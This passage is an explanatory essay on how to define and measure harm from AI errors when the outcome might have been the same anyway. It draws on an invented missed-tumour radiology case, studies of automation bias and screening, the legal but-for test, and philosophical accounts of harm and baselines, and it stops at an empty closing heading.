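# Defining and measuring harm from AI errors when the outcome might have been the same anyway

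## When an AI error changes an outcome

An AI error is an output or action of an AI system that is wrong by the standard set for the task, whether or not it affects anyone. Some errors seriously harm people, while others change nothing because somebody catches them or the same result would have come about anyway. Telling them apart requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the error. Philosophers, statisticians and lawyers worked on that comparison long before anyone applied it to AI, and they did not all agree on how to make it.

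In an invented case, a hospital runs an AI tool over its scans, and a radiologist then reads each scan with the tool's marks on the screen. One patient's scan contains a small tumour, but the tool doesn't mark it and the radiologist reports the scan as clear. Fourteen months later the patient comes back with symptoms, and a new scan shows a cancer that has spread. The patient dies within the year.

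The tool missed a tumour on a scan, and the patient died. Whether the error changed the outcome depends on whether a doctor without the tool would have seen the tumour, whether treatment would have worked, and whether a later check would have caught the tumour.

### What the difference depends on

Removing an AI tool would not help a patient whose tumour the radiologist would have missed without it. Some tumours are that hard to see. An interval cancer is one found after a clear screening and before the next appointment, and radiologists sometimes check the earlier images for signs of it. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, did this for 119 Swiss cases and found no visible sign of cancer in 82 (69%). Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital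 breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewed 46 Norwegian cases on a finer scale. Eight showed an obvious finding at the site of the cancer, 19 showed nothing that would have justified calling the woman back, and the other 19 were in between. The Norwegian reviewers knew from the biopsy where each cancer was, which makes a faint shadow much easier to call obvious.

Human readers had already missed those cancers, though, so they are a poor guide to a tumour that an AI tool missed. *Automation bias in action*, an eye-tracking study, provides a more direct test. Ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) judged 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial tool's prompts. The set included 14 cancers that the tool failed to flag. The readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) on those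 14 was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the tool. An unaided reader would therefore usually have found the tumour, and the absence of a prompt seems to have made readers more likely to miss it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, treats the result as a signal only, because the study was small and its test set deliberately included a high share of errors.

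A typical reader in that study missed 61% of these tumours with the tool and 29% without it. Even if we take these figures at face value, up to 29 of every 61 misses with the tool, a little under half, could be tumours that the same reader would have missed anyway.

Whether a missed tumour changes survival also depends on treatment. If the tumour had already spread beyond cure by the day of the scan, an earlier diagnosis would have changed what the patient knew and perhaps how the last months went, but the patient would still have died of the cancer. The evidence that AI helps find more tumours is much better than the evidence that it saves more lives. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised more than 105,000 women, AI-supported reading raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. None of the trial's three published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez points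 out, so the effect on deaths is unknown.

The effect of later checks is harder to judge, because they can happen with or without the tool. Hospitals do find missed cancers in other ways. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 breast cancers found after a clear screening mammogram: nine on extra MRI scans of high-risk patients, eight as lumps that could be felt, and one by chance on a chest scan. The median delay was 239 days, which may do no harm if a tumour grows slowly but may be fatal if it grows fast.

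If someone catches the tool's error in time, it is a near miss, an error that could have caused harm but did not. But suppose the hospital used to have two radiologists read every scan and dropped one when it bought the tool. Even if the first radiologist would have missed the tumour unaided, the second might have found it, and the patient has lost that chance. How hard a second reader looks may also depend on where the first opinion came from. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching a correct final decision when the wrong first opinion came from an AI rather than a colleague.

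The main combinations look like this.

| Unaided doctor sees the tumour? | Early treatment works? | Later check catches it in time? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The patient dies with the tool and would have lived without it |
| No | Yes | No | The patient dies either way |
| Yes | No | No | The patient dies either way |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The patient lives either way, and the error is a near miss |
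| No | Yes | Only without the tool, which replaced a second reader | The patient dies with the tool and would have lived without it |

### Error, outcome, cause and blame

People who discuss a case like this tend to confuse the error, the bad outcome, the causal link between them, and the blame, though each can occur without the others.

An AI tool's error on a scan is distinct from the patient's outcome, which also depends on what the doctor does. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) models AI-assisted radiology with separate variables for the true diagnosis, the predicted diagnosis, the physician's actions and the patient's outcome. In this model, a wrong prediction affects the patient only through the physician's actions. The model also includes the tool's track record, since doctors learn over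 time where a tool does well. It assumes that a better record makes correct predictions more useful and wrong ones more damaging. On that assumption, the same missed tumour could be harmless if doctors don't believe the tool but fatal if they trust it.

A bad outcome can occur without an error. Many of the women in the Swiss review had a cancer that no reader could have found on the earlier image. Even when there is an error, it may not have caused the bad outcome, for example if the tumour was incurable from the start.

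Causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*; the law often holds people responsible for harm that somebody else caused. Experiments show that judgments of blame can depend heavily on conduct. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer, who came to harm after chemotherapy in every version. The versions differed in whether the hospital's AI had recommended a standard or a nonstandard dose and whether the physician had accepted the advice. As the title indicates, following the advice could count in the physician's favour.

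A doctor may also be blamed for an error that an AI made. When a radiologist confirms or rejects an AI's suggestion, most legal experts hold the radiologist responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. The Medical Protection Society, which defends British doctors against claims, partly disagrees. It says doctors should not automatically be liable when a tool that others built or installed contributes to harm, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*. In the invented case, a court could find the radiologist careless for relying on the tool and still find that the carelessness did not harm the patient.

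### Actual and counterfactual outcomes

The actual outcome is what happened to the patient. The counterfactual outcome is what would have happened to the same patient if the error had not occurred or the AI had not been used.

Statisticians have a compact notation for the pair. Let Y record whether the patient is alive five years after the scan, with 1 for alive and 0 for dead. Y1 is the value Y takes if the hospital uses the AI, and Y0 is the value it takes if the hospital does not. (The number after the Y marks the condition, so "Y1 = 0" means that the patient dies when the hospital uses the AI.) The effect of the AI on this patient is the difference, Y1 − Y0. There are four possible kinds of patient:

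- Y1 = 0 and Y0 = 1: the patient dies with the AI and would have lived without it, an effect of −1.
- Y1 = 0 and Y0 = 0: the patient dies either way, an effect of 0.
- Y1 = 1 and Y0 = 1: the patient lives either way, an effect of 0.
- Y1 = 1 and Y0 = 0: the patient lives because of the AI, an effect of +1.

The patient in the invented case died after a reading with the AI, so Y1 = 0. That rules out the last two kinds, but we can't tell from the death alone which of the first two applies.

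Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Nobody can observe the effect, because nobody can observe both values for the same unit. In one of Holland's examples, a fourth-grade pupil spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, so nobody can observe the score that the pupil would have earned in the standard programme. Holland points out that even someone who flicks a light switch and compares before with after is assuming that the light would have stayed as it was if left alone. That assumption is much easier to believe for a light bulb than for a child, although it would fail for a bulb that had been flickering all evening.

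More recent textbook-style treatments make the same point more sharply. *Causal Inference* (2025) describes the task as a missing-data problem in which at least one of the two values is always missing. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) calls the limit logical, not merely statistical. In its example, a researcher who wants to say what would have happened to a patient called Zeus without his transplant has to use data from patients who did not receive one and make assumptions about how closely they resemble him.

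When a radiologist using an AI tool misses a tumour, the hospital can give the saved scan to another radiologist, without the tool, and see whether that person finds the tumour. The eye-tracking study worked this way, and the six weeks between its two rounds gave the readers time to forget the first. The result is only an estimate of what the original radiologist would have done that day, with the same queue of scans waiting. The course of the patient's illness can't be rerun, so evidence about whether early treatment would have worked has to come from other patients with similar tumours.

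### The but-for test

Courts make the same comparison when they apply the but-for test, asking whether the outcome would have been avoided had the event not occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law, and says it appeals because it seems to isolate whether the defendant's act made a difference to what happened. In the notation above, the patient's death passes the test when Y1 = 0 and Y0 = 1. Philosophers use much the same comparison in a theory of harm called the counterfactual comparative account.

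The test is short, but two things have to be fixed before anyone can apply it.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines the fact that X had the value x as a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred had X had some other value x′. To apply this test to an AI error, someone has to choose x′, which takes the place of the error. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system that is more accurate overall than human readers overlooks an operable brain tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that the patient would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis. The hospital might still answer that using the system is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with what could have happened under that policy. Further study of the scan will not settle this, because the two sides disagree about the baseline,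 meaning what the actual outcome should be compared with.

The other is how to describe the outcome. Suppose surgery would have given the patient only two more years. If the outcome is "died of the cancer", the miss fails the test because the patient would have died of it anyway, but if the outcome is "died of the cancer that year", the miss passes. Two experts could agree on every medical fact and still give opposite answers because neither had said which outcome they meant. Recording Y in months of life instead of as alive or dead would reveal the disagreement.

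Passing the test does not settle liability either, because Anglo-American law also requires proximate cause. A causal link can be real but too remote or too strange to support liability. The encyclopedia's example is a stabbing victim who refuses treatment on religious grounds, knowing that the refusal will be fatal. The test also gives awkward answers when a second cause would have produced the same death anyway.

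### Who has to answer, and why

Evaluators, courts and incident reporters all face the question, but they do not need the same answer.

Evaluators want to know a tool's effect across many patients, usually to decide whether a hospital should use it or replace it. They don't need to know which patients the tool saved or lost if they can estimate the net effect. But the tools keep changing, and Zhang and colleagues note that running a new randomised trial for every update is rarely feasible. They propose reusing data from an earlier trial to put bounds on the new version's effect. This assumes, among other things, that a correct prediction never leaves a patient worse off than a wrong one would have. They concede that this assumption can fail if doctors act contrary to the predictions.

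A court has to decide whether somebody owes compensation in one patient's case. An average over thousands of scans is evidence about that patient, but it can't settle the case by itself. Such cases are starting to appear. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI use as a possible factor.

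Incident reporters, meaning the hospital staff, regulators and database keepers who log what went wrong, mostly want to prevent a recurrence. They often have to file and grade a report before anyone has worked out what would have happened without the error, and prevention can go ahead without that answer. Patient Safety Learning's *Woman died after one-year delay in cancer diagnosis* (2026), which doesn't mention AI, concerns a 79-year-old who died of lung cancer in Nottingham in May 2025. After the inquest, the NHS trust was instructed to take action. A hospital that delays a diagnosis for a year has a problem to fix, even if this patient would have died on the same day anyway.

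## Harm as being worse off than one would have been

The but-for test determines whether an outcome would have happened anyway, but not whether the outcome was bad for anyone. The counterfactual comparative account (CCA), a philosophical theory of harm, applies a similar comparison to how well a person's life goes. It holds that an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off had it not occurred, and benefits them if and only if they would have been worse off. Carlson (2018) argues against the CCA in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, but writes that it probably has more supporters than any other account of harm.

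Let W1 stand for how well a patient's whole life goes if an AI tool misses a tumour, and W0 for how well the same life would have gone if the tool had marked it. The miss harms the patient if W1 is lower than W0, and the size of the harm is W0 − W1.

Supporters usually explain "would have been" in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have gone. Hanna (2015) defends the CCA in *Harm* and uses the closest world in which the event does not occur, where "closest" means most similar to the actual one. For the missed tumour, that would be a world with the same patient, scan and radiologist but a mark on the screen. It is often unclear which world is closest, and the philosopher Adam Wingårdh argues in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that most ordinary cases have no definite answer.

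Safety assessors also ask about errors that have not happened yet. In Carlson's example, escaping from a North Korean labour camp would benefit a prisoner because staying would be worse, even though the reader, who has never been in a camp, is better off than the prisoner would be either way. Likewise, an assessor who asks whether a wrong insulin dose would harm a diabetic should compare the patient's condition after that dose with their condition after the right dose, not with the condition of someone who doesn't need insulin.

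### Why the account is popular

The CCA is simple, and it works with almost any theory of what makes a life go well, whether only pleasure matters or health or friendship matters too. It also allows for degrees of harm. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, state the account in terms of how much an event harms somebody, so an error that deprives a patient of ten good years is a greater harm than one that deprives a patient of a single year.

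The best-known advantage of the CCA is that it can explain how death harms someone. Suppose a fault in an AI-controlled drug pump kills a sleeping patient of 40 who would otherwise have lived happily to 80. The patient feels nothing, then or later, so it is hard to identify a moment at which they are badly off. On the CCA, the death is still a great harm, because a life of 40 years is much worse for the patient than a happy life of 80. If the remaining years would have held little except misery, the same comparison could show that the death was no harm.

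According to Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended an account of this kind in 1984. Later defences include Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) and Neil Feit's book *Bad things* (2023).

### Overall harm and harm in one respect

The CCA is normally an account of overall harm, which takes everything good and bad about an event together. An event can harm someone in one respect while benefiting them overall. Carlson's example is a rescuer who breaks a person's leg while saving their life. *Some Acts Really Harm* gives the example of a parent who holds a struggling child still for a vaccination.

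AI errors can have the same mixed effects. Suppose a tool flags a harmless spot on a scan and the patient has a painful biopsy, during which the doctor notices a tumour nearby and removes it. The false alarm hurt the patient but also saved their life. An incident form with a single box for "harm" could record only one of those facts.

### Harm as a bad state

Some philosophers defend a non-comparative account, on which harming someone means causing them to be in a bad state, whatever would have happened otherwise. Elizabeth Harman counts a state as bad if it is worse in some respect than life in a healthy body. Such states include pain, disease, deformity and early death. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, objects that such a list doesn't explain why harm should be limited to health. On Shiffrin's own view, a harm is a condition so foreign to a person that it clashes severely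 with their will.

The two approaches give different results in the following hypothetical case. An AI prescribing system recommends the wrong drug for a patient's nerve pain, and a doctor prescribes it. The drug stops the nerve pain but causes equally severe stomach pain for a week. The right drug would have had no effect, because this patient's body breaks it down too quickly, and the nerve pain would have lasted the same week.

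On the CCA, the error did the patient no overall harm, because it replaced one week of pain with another. It harmed them with respect to the stomach and benefited them with respect to the nerve. On Harman's view, the error harmed the patient because it caused a bad state.

If the nerve pain would instead have been twice as bad, the error is a lucky benefit on the CCA but still a harm on a bad-state view. Harman replies to some cases like this by arguing that a doctor who makes a patient less ill has not caused a bad state, only prevented a worse one. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, accepts this reply for some cases but not all. In his counterexample, a magician gives a new arm to someone who has just lost one, but the new arm hurts when its owner raises it and often goes numb. The magician has caused a new bad state, yet it would be odd to say that the magician harmed the person. The stomach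 pain is also a new bad state, so Harman's reply doesn't cover it.

The bad-state view does explain why a doctor should treat the stomach pain even if the patient came out ahead. Shiffrin makes this point about a surgeon who amputates a crushed leg to save a patient's life. The patient still needs pain relief and an artificial leg. A supporter of the CCA can usually agree by pointing to harm in one respect. But this fails if the right drug would have caused worse stomach pain of the same kind. The patient would then not have been better off in any respect with the right drug, so the CCA finds no harm, either overall or in any one respect. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, think this kind of verdict can't be right, and the same problem arises whenever a second cause would have done as much damage or more.

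The bad-state view has a larger problem with AI errors, though, because many errors take something from people who remain well off. Rabenberg describes a genius whose brain injury leaves them with average intelligence. That is not a bad state, but the injury plainly harmed them. A defender of the view could say that early death is a bad state, as Harman does, but a death is early only by comparison with a longer life, so this reply reintroduces the comparison.

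Rabenberg and Shiffrin also disagree about whether losing a thousand dollars harms a billionaire. Shiffrin thinks it doesn't. Rabenberg thinks it is a small harm, and the same harm whether the billionaire dropped the money or a thief took it. The thief also wrongs the billionaire, but that is separate from the harm.

### Wronging someone who is no worse off

*Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* quotes Feinberg's definition of wronging, in which one person wrongs another by violating that person's right without justification or excuse. The paper also gives a contractualist definition, in which you wrong someone if you don't treat them as a person to whom you owe a justification. Neither definition requires the victim to end up worse off.

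Suppose a lender uses an AI system to screen loan applications and write the refusal letters. One applicant earns too little to qualify, so any honest review would have ended in a refusal, but the letter cites a missed payment that never happened. The false reason did not change the outcome, but on the contractualist account the lender still wronged the applicant, because it owed them a justification and gave a false one. On Feinberg's definition, more depends on whether applicants have a right to the true reason and whether the lender had any excuse for not checking.

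One reason to call this harm is that people tend to take "no harm" to mean "nothing to complain about". Feinberg, however, did not think a wrong was enough by itself to count as harm. As Shiffrin explains, Feinberg's idea of legal harm requires both harm in a broader sense and a rights violation, so it covers fewer cases.

There is also a good reason to keep the two words apart. Hanna, following the philosopher Ben Bradley, compares a boulder that falls on someone with one that somebody pushes. The victim's injuries are the same, and only the blame differs. Hanna thinks people often "moralise" harm, meaning they are quicker to see harm in an act they already think is wrong. In the loan case, mixing up the two could lead to the wrong remedy. The applicant needs the true reason and perhaps a fresh review, but paying them the value of a loan they could never have had would make no sense. But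 *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* cites David McCarthy's argument that people can owe compensation for imposing a risk that harmed nobody.

The letter may have harmed the applicant even if it didn't affect the refusal. The applicant may spend months disputing the missed payment instead of applying for a smaller loan, and other lenders may see the false record. Under the CCA, these are ordinary harms because the applicant would have been better off without the letter. Some people would also say that honest treatment is itself part of a good life, in which case the fabrication leaves the applicant worse off even if it has no other effects. The CCA can't settle whether they are right because it leaves open what well-being consists of.

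### Whether the account gives harm too little weight

Shiffrin points out that preventing harm seems more urgent than providing a benefit of the same size, or even a larger one. A surgeon may break an unconscious patient's arm if that is the only way to save their life. But if a surgeon harms a healthy patient without consent to give them an extra advantage, the patient could reasonably demand compensation, even if they were glad of the result. An account that treats harm and benefit symmetrically does not explain this difference.

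Folland's *Harm* (2025) discusses a related puzzle from the philosopher Kaila Draper. Death deprives people of good things, but so does failing to win the lottery, and only death seems to be a misfortune that deserves grief. Folland thinks the CCA faces a parallel challenge. Under the CCA, an AI error that costs someone their savings and one that costs them an equally large windfall could count as equal harms, though most people would react to them very differently.

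Carlson's objection is harder to avoid because it assumes so little. It starts from the principle that if one possible event would benefit you and its alternative would not, you have at least some self-interested reason to prefer the beneficial one. Then a machine picks one of two coins and tosses it:

- Coin 1 pays $2,000 for heads and $1,000 for tails.
- Coin 2 costs the player $2,000 for heads and $1,000 for tails.

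Suppose coin 1 lands tails and the player wins $1,000. If it had not landed tails, it would presumably have landed heads and paid $2,000, so on the CCA, winning $1,000 harms the player. If coin 2 lands tails, the player loses $1,000 but would otherwise have lost $2,000, so losing $1,000 benefits them. By Carlson's principle, the player then has a reason to prefer losing $1,000 to winning $1,000, which is absurd.

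Labels of harm and benefit can mislead in much the same way with AI tools. Suppose a patient can choose between two hospitals. At the first, they would live nine more years, but the hospital's AI tool has replaced a method that would have given them ten. At the second, they would live two more years, and the tool has replaced a method that would have given them one. On the CCA, using the tool harms the patient at the first hospital and benefits them at the second, even though the patient should choose the first because they would live longer there.

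Carlson considers changing the account so that an event harms someone whenever a better alternative was possible. That deals with the coins, but it also means you harm a stranger by giving them $1,000 if you could have given them $2,000. Another option is to say that an event harms someone only relative to a particular alternative. Carlson borrows Bradley's reply that almost anything a person does is worse for somebody than one alternative and better than another, so nobody could obey a rule against harming.

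Feit defends the CCA by expecting harm to explain less. In *Harming by Failing to Benefit* (2017), Feit accepts that the CCA counts some failures to benefit people as harms, and argues that this fits several plausible views of harm's moral significance. *Bad things* goes further, according to the abstract in University at Buffalo's *Oxford University Press to publish book by Neil Feit*, and argues that our reasons against harming others are relatively weak in themselves and become strong only when those others have a legitimate interest in our behaviour. Folland disagrees in *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023), arguing that Feit's cases against common-sense views of harm are not genuine counterexamples.

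Hanna defends the CCA more modestly, arguing that it identifies harms and that we need other theories, such as theories of rights and of what people deserve, to work out how much each harm matters. This is a reasonable answer to Shiffrin and to the puzzle about savings and windfalls. It does not answer Carlson, and neither does the claim that reasons against harm are weak, because the player with the coins has no reason to prefer the loss. Feit has also argued that a harmful option can be better for someone than a beneficial one. This saves the CCA, but only by giving up Carlson's principle. Anyone who accepts Feit's argument should rank options by how well off each would leave people, not by whether they are "harmful" or "beneficial".

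### Bradley's proposal to drop harm

If comparing well-being is enough, we may not need the concept of harm. Bradley argued in 2012 that philosophers should stop using it in ethical theory. As Johansson and Risberg describe the argument, every tidy account of harm fails in some cases, which suggests that the concept is a jumble. Bradley did not deny that we have reasons to avoid hurting people.

Johansson and Risberg reply that the failure of existing accounts doesn't show that the concept is a jumble. People can murder by poison or by pushing someone out of an aeroplane, but murder is still one concept, and it is useful because it covers such different acts. They propose that to harm someone is simply to affect their well-being adversely. Folland suggests instead that an event harms someone exactly when that person could fittingly disfavour it for their own sake. In *Doing Away with Skepticism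 about Harm* (2025), Folland examines several arguments for dropping the concept and finds none convincing.

Both proposals avoid some of the CCA's odd verdicts, but they give an investigator less guidance. Johansson and Risberg concede that theirs is less informative than its rivals. To judge whether a missed tumour affected a patient adversely, a hospital still has to find out what would have happened if the tumour had been caught, a step the CCA at least makes explicit.

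An evaluator who followed Bradley and avoided the word "harm" would lose fairly little. A report on an AI tool can instead give survival, pain and cost with and without the tool. Readers would learn more from those figures than from a count of harmful errors.

A regulator would lose more without a general term for harm, because it has to specify when a rule applies. John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may use coercion only to prevent harm to others requires some distinction between harming people and merely displeasing them. Folland argues that the principle can be plausible even if every account of harm has problems. Without a general term, a regulator would have to list every loss that counts, such as death, injury, pain and lost income. If an AI system then caused an unlisted kind of loss, the rule would not cover it until somebody added it.

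## Choosing what to compare the outcome with

Under the CCA, a decision not to help someone can count as a harm, which philosophers call the omission problem. In Bradley's example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so under the CCA, Batman harmed him by keeping them. Most people would say Batman merely failed to benefit Robin.

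Many AI errors are also omissions. In the invented case, the tool failed to put a mark on a screen, but it did nothing to the patient's body. Anyone who calls that failure a harm has to explain how it differs from keeping the golf clubs.

### Failing to help

Hanna answers that the CCA applies only to events, and that many failures to help are not events. For example, if Batman has $100 in his pocket and never thinks of giving it to Robin, no event has occurred. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, objects that this rewards thoughtlessness. On Hanna's view, Batman does no harm if he passes a drowning Robin and never thinks of helping, but he does harm if he considers helping and decides against it. The same view implies that a tool that processed a scan and gave it a low score could harm the patient, but a tool that never opened the file might not.

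Klocksiem's *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) gives a different answer by separating the existence of harm from responsibility for it. Robin suffers harm even though Batman doesn't do any. According to *Doing Harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023), Klocksiem holds that people do harm only if they contribute significantly to the chain of events behind it or breach a moral obligation. Batman was passive and owed Robin nothing. A hospital owes its patients a careful reading, so it can do harm by failing to give one.

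Carlson and colleagues don't think this works. Someone who performs a kick kicks, and similarly, if Batman does something that is a harm to Robin, it is hard to see how he avoids harming Robin. They also argue that Klocksiem needs "negative events", such as Robin's not being happier. Once those count as events, the CCA implies that there is a harm every time someone goes without a benefit.

Their last objection changes the story so that Batman has two sets of clubs, one very good and one even better. He gives Robin the very good set, but would otherwise have given him the better one. On Klocksiem's principles, Batman harms Robin by giving him that set, yet would have done no harm by keeping both. A charity that gave a clinic a good AI tool instead of a slightly better one would be in the same position.

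Beckers and colleagues instead compare the outcome with what the person could expect. Suppose a diner leaves a restaurant without tipping. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, it is natural to say that the diner harmed the waiter. It isn't natural to say so in a European country where nobody expects a tip, even though the diner did the same thing. Likewise, in the golf clubs example, if Robin were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season, Batman would seem to harm him by keeping the clubs.

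This explains why the missed tumour differs from the golf clubs, since people who go for a scan expect the hospital to look for tumours. But it doesn't settle how good a search they could expect.

### Seven baselines for one missed tumour

Suppose the patient lived for two years after the scan, and the same radiologist would have missed the tumour without the tool. A radiologist of ordinary skill would have found it, and surgery would have given the patient ten years. If the tool had marked the tumour, the same radiologist would have looked again and found it, and surgery would also have given the patient ten years. The hospital could also have offered an MRI scan, which would have shown a second tumour, and removing both would have given the patient fifteen years.

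| Baseline | The patient's life on that baseline | Harm? |
|---|---|---|
| No action: nobody scans the patient | Two years | No |
| The patient's earlier state, on the day of the scan | Alive, with no symptoms | Yes, because the patient has since died |
| Practice before the AI: the same radiologist without the tool | Two years | No |
| A competent human | Ten years | Yes, eight years lost |
| The same system working correctly | Ten years | Yes, eight years lost |
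| The best available alternative: an MRI scan | Fifteen years | Yes, thirteen years lost |
| What the patient was entitled to | Ten years if that was a competent reading, two if it was only a reading by this tool | Depends on the entitlement |

Some of these verdicts would change if the facts were slightly different. If the clear report led the patient to ignore early symptoms, they might have lived longer without the scan. If the tool had replaced a second radiologist who would have found the tumour, the comparison with past practice would show a harm too.

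Part of the disagreement in the table is about which event to judge. "The AI harmed the patient" could refer to the tool's error or to the hospital's use of the tool. The error harmed this patient, because the radiologist would have found the tumour if the tool had marked it. The hospital's use of the tool did not, because the radiologist would also have missed the tumour working alone.

In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman proposes two tests for a good baseline. It should hold external factors constant and replace the event with something that neither helps nor harms the person. The best available alternative fails the second test, because a hospital can give a patient less than the best possible care without harming them. Past practice can fail it too. If the old service harmed patients, a tool could improve on it and still harm them.

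Immerman's own baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing to the person. This also handles some cases where a second cause would have produced the same outcome. It seems too lenient for diagnosis, because a hospital that overlooked every tumour would leave most of its patients no worse off than if it had never scanned them.

### Comparing with the past

Comparing the outcome with the patient's earlier state is attractive because an investigator can look that state up instead of estimating what would have happened. But this comparison can make a helpful treatment look harmful. Immerman describes a patient whose disease is getting steadily worse and whose doctor slows the decline with a treatment. The treatment helps, but the patient is still worse off after it than before because of the disease.

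*What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) defends a historical-baseline account that avoids this mistake. On this account, an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be worse off than before, so the treatment did no harm because the disease caused the decline.

Immerman tests a similar view on a case in which someone pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car. The push saves the pedestrian's life, but it also skins their knee, which leaves them worse off than a moment earlier. Zhou could answer that the account covers harm in one respect, so it counts the push as harming the pedestrian's knee but leaves open whether it harmed them overall.

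The historical view, which compares a person's condition with what it was before, is harder to apply to people who were already badly off. In an example from *Harm and Causation* (Northcott, 2015), someone stops a surgeon from curing your blindness. You are as blind as before, but that person has harmed you. An AI triage system that wrongly removed a blind patient from a surgery list would raise the same problem. Zhou, in *What it means to suffer harm*, defends the historical view against the objection that people can be harmed without getting worse. That objection is still hard to answer in medicine, because much of a doctor's work is making sick people better.

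The historical account doesn't remove the need for counterfactuals either. Zhou relies on common-sense judgments about causes rather than a particular theory of causation. In the invented case, cancer made the patient worse. To show that missing the tumour was also a cause, an investigator would normally have to show that treatment would have worked.

### Default action and default utility

Two groups of researchers have made the choice of baseline part of their formal definitions of harm. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson compare what an agent did with a default action. Beckers and colleagues compare the outcome with a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm.

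An assessor can choose a default action, something the agent could have done, and ask how much better off the person would have been under it. In the golf clubs example, the natural default is that Batman keeps the clubs, which he did, so he did no harm. But if Batman were a shop clerk and Robin had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm Robin.

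The definition gives odd results if the assessor picks the wrong default. "No treatment" is an obvious choice in a drug trial. But if a hospital used that default, an AI triage system that turned every patient away would count as causing no harm, because it would be doing exactly what the default prescribes.

Richens and colleagues have two replies to this. First, they subtract a penalty for harm from well-being, and patients who get no treatment would do badly on well-being. Second, they vary the default with the agent's duties. The default is the required treatment for a doctor whose guidelines require one, but it is no treatment for a passing bystander, who only fails to benefit the patient by not treating them. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) also replaces the "no treatment" default when several treatments exist, and defines harm relative to the existing standard of care.

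Using "follow the guidelines" as the default can also miss harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a standard, reliable drug to a patient who then has a rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. The drug clearly harmed the patient, but with this default the harm is zero because the doctor followed the guidelines. Likewise, if guidelines required radiologists to rely on an AI tool, a radiologist who did so would be counted as harming no one, however many tumours they missed.

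Richens and colleagues answer that they never said default actions were harmless. They claim only that no action is harmful compared with itself, which is trivially true. An assessor who wants to know whether the drug harmed the allergic patient should compare it with no treatment. Beckers and colleagues respond that someone still has to say which defaults are legitimate, and that Richens and colleagues give no systematic way to do so. The answer from Richens and colleagues does save their definition, but an assessor who can choose the default after seeing the result can often determine the verdict.

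A default utility avoids the allergy problem, because it doesn't have to be the result of any default action. On this definition, an event harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The outcome leaves the person below the default utility.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The notion of cause here is broader than the but-for test, and the difference matters when a second cause would have had the same effect. The allergic patient meets both conditions if the default is ordinary health, because without the drug they would have had only the milder illness.

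Under the second condition, doctors who could not have done better do not count as having caused harm. A successful operation that can only prolong a dying patient's life leaves the patient far below ordinary health, but it does not harm them. Similarly, a tool that misses an incurable tumour does no harm if finding it would have changed nothing.

Richens and colleagues give counterexamples to this definition too. Suppose Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve takes pity on him and replaces it. If the default is the amount Bob started with, he doesn't end up below it, so by this definition the theft did not harm him. Nor would an AI system harm a bank customer by wrongly charging her $200 if a clerk refunded the money before she noticed. Beckers and colleagues accept that conclusion and say that Richens and colleagues confuse harm with blame. That is a fair reply about harm, but a bank that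 recorded only harms would miss the overcharges its staff had refunded in time.

In another counterexample, Eve plans to rob Robin but would not dare if he were carrying a golf club. Batman doesn't know this and keeps the clubs, and Eve robs Robin. If the default is that Robin has no clubs and nobody robs him, Batman's decision harmed him. Beckers and colleagues accept this too, pointing out that forest fires can harm people even though nobody thinks the fires are to blame.

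Their definition is therefore broad. If a developer decided not to donate a tool to a clinic, and the clinic then missed a tumour that the tool would have found, the developer's decision could count as harming the patient. A regulator could not use that finding without a separate account of what the developer owed the patient. With a default action, the assessor has to consider duties earlier, when choosing the default.

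### Letting the context choose

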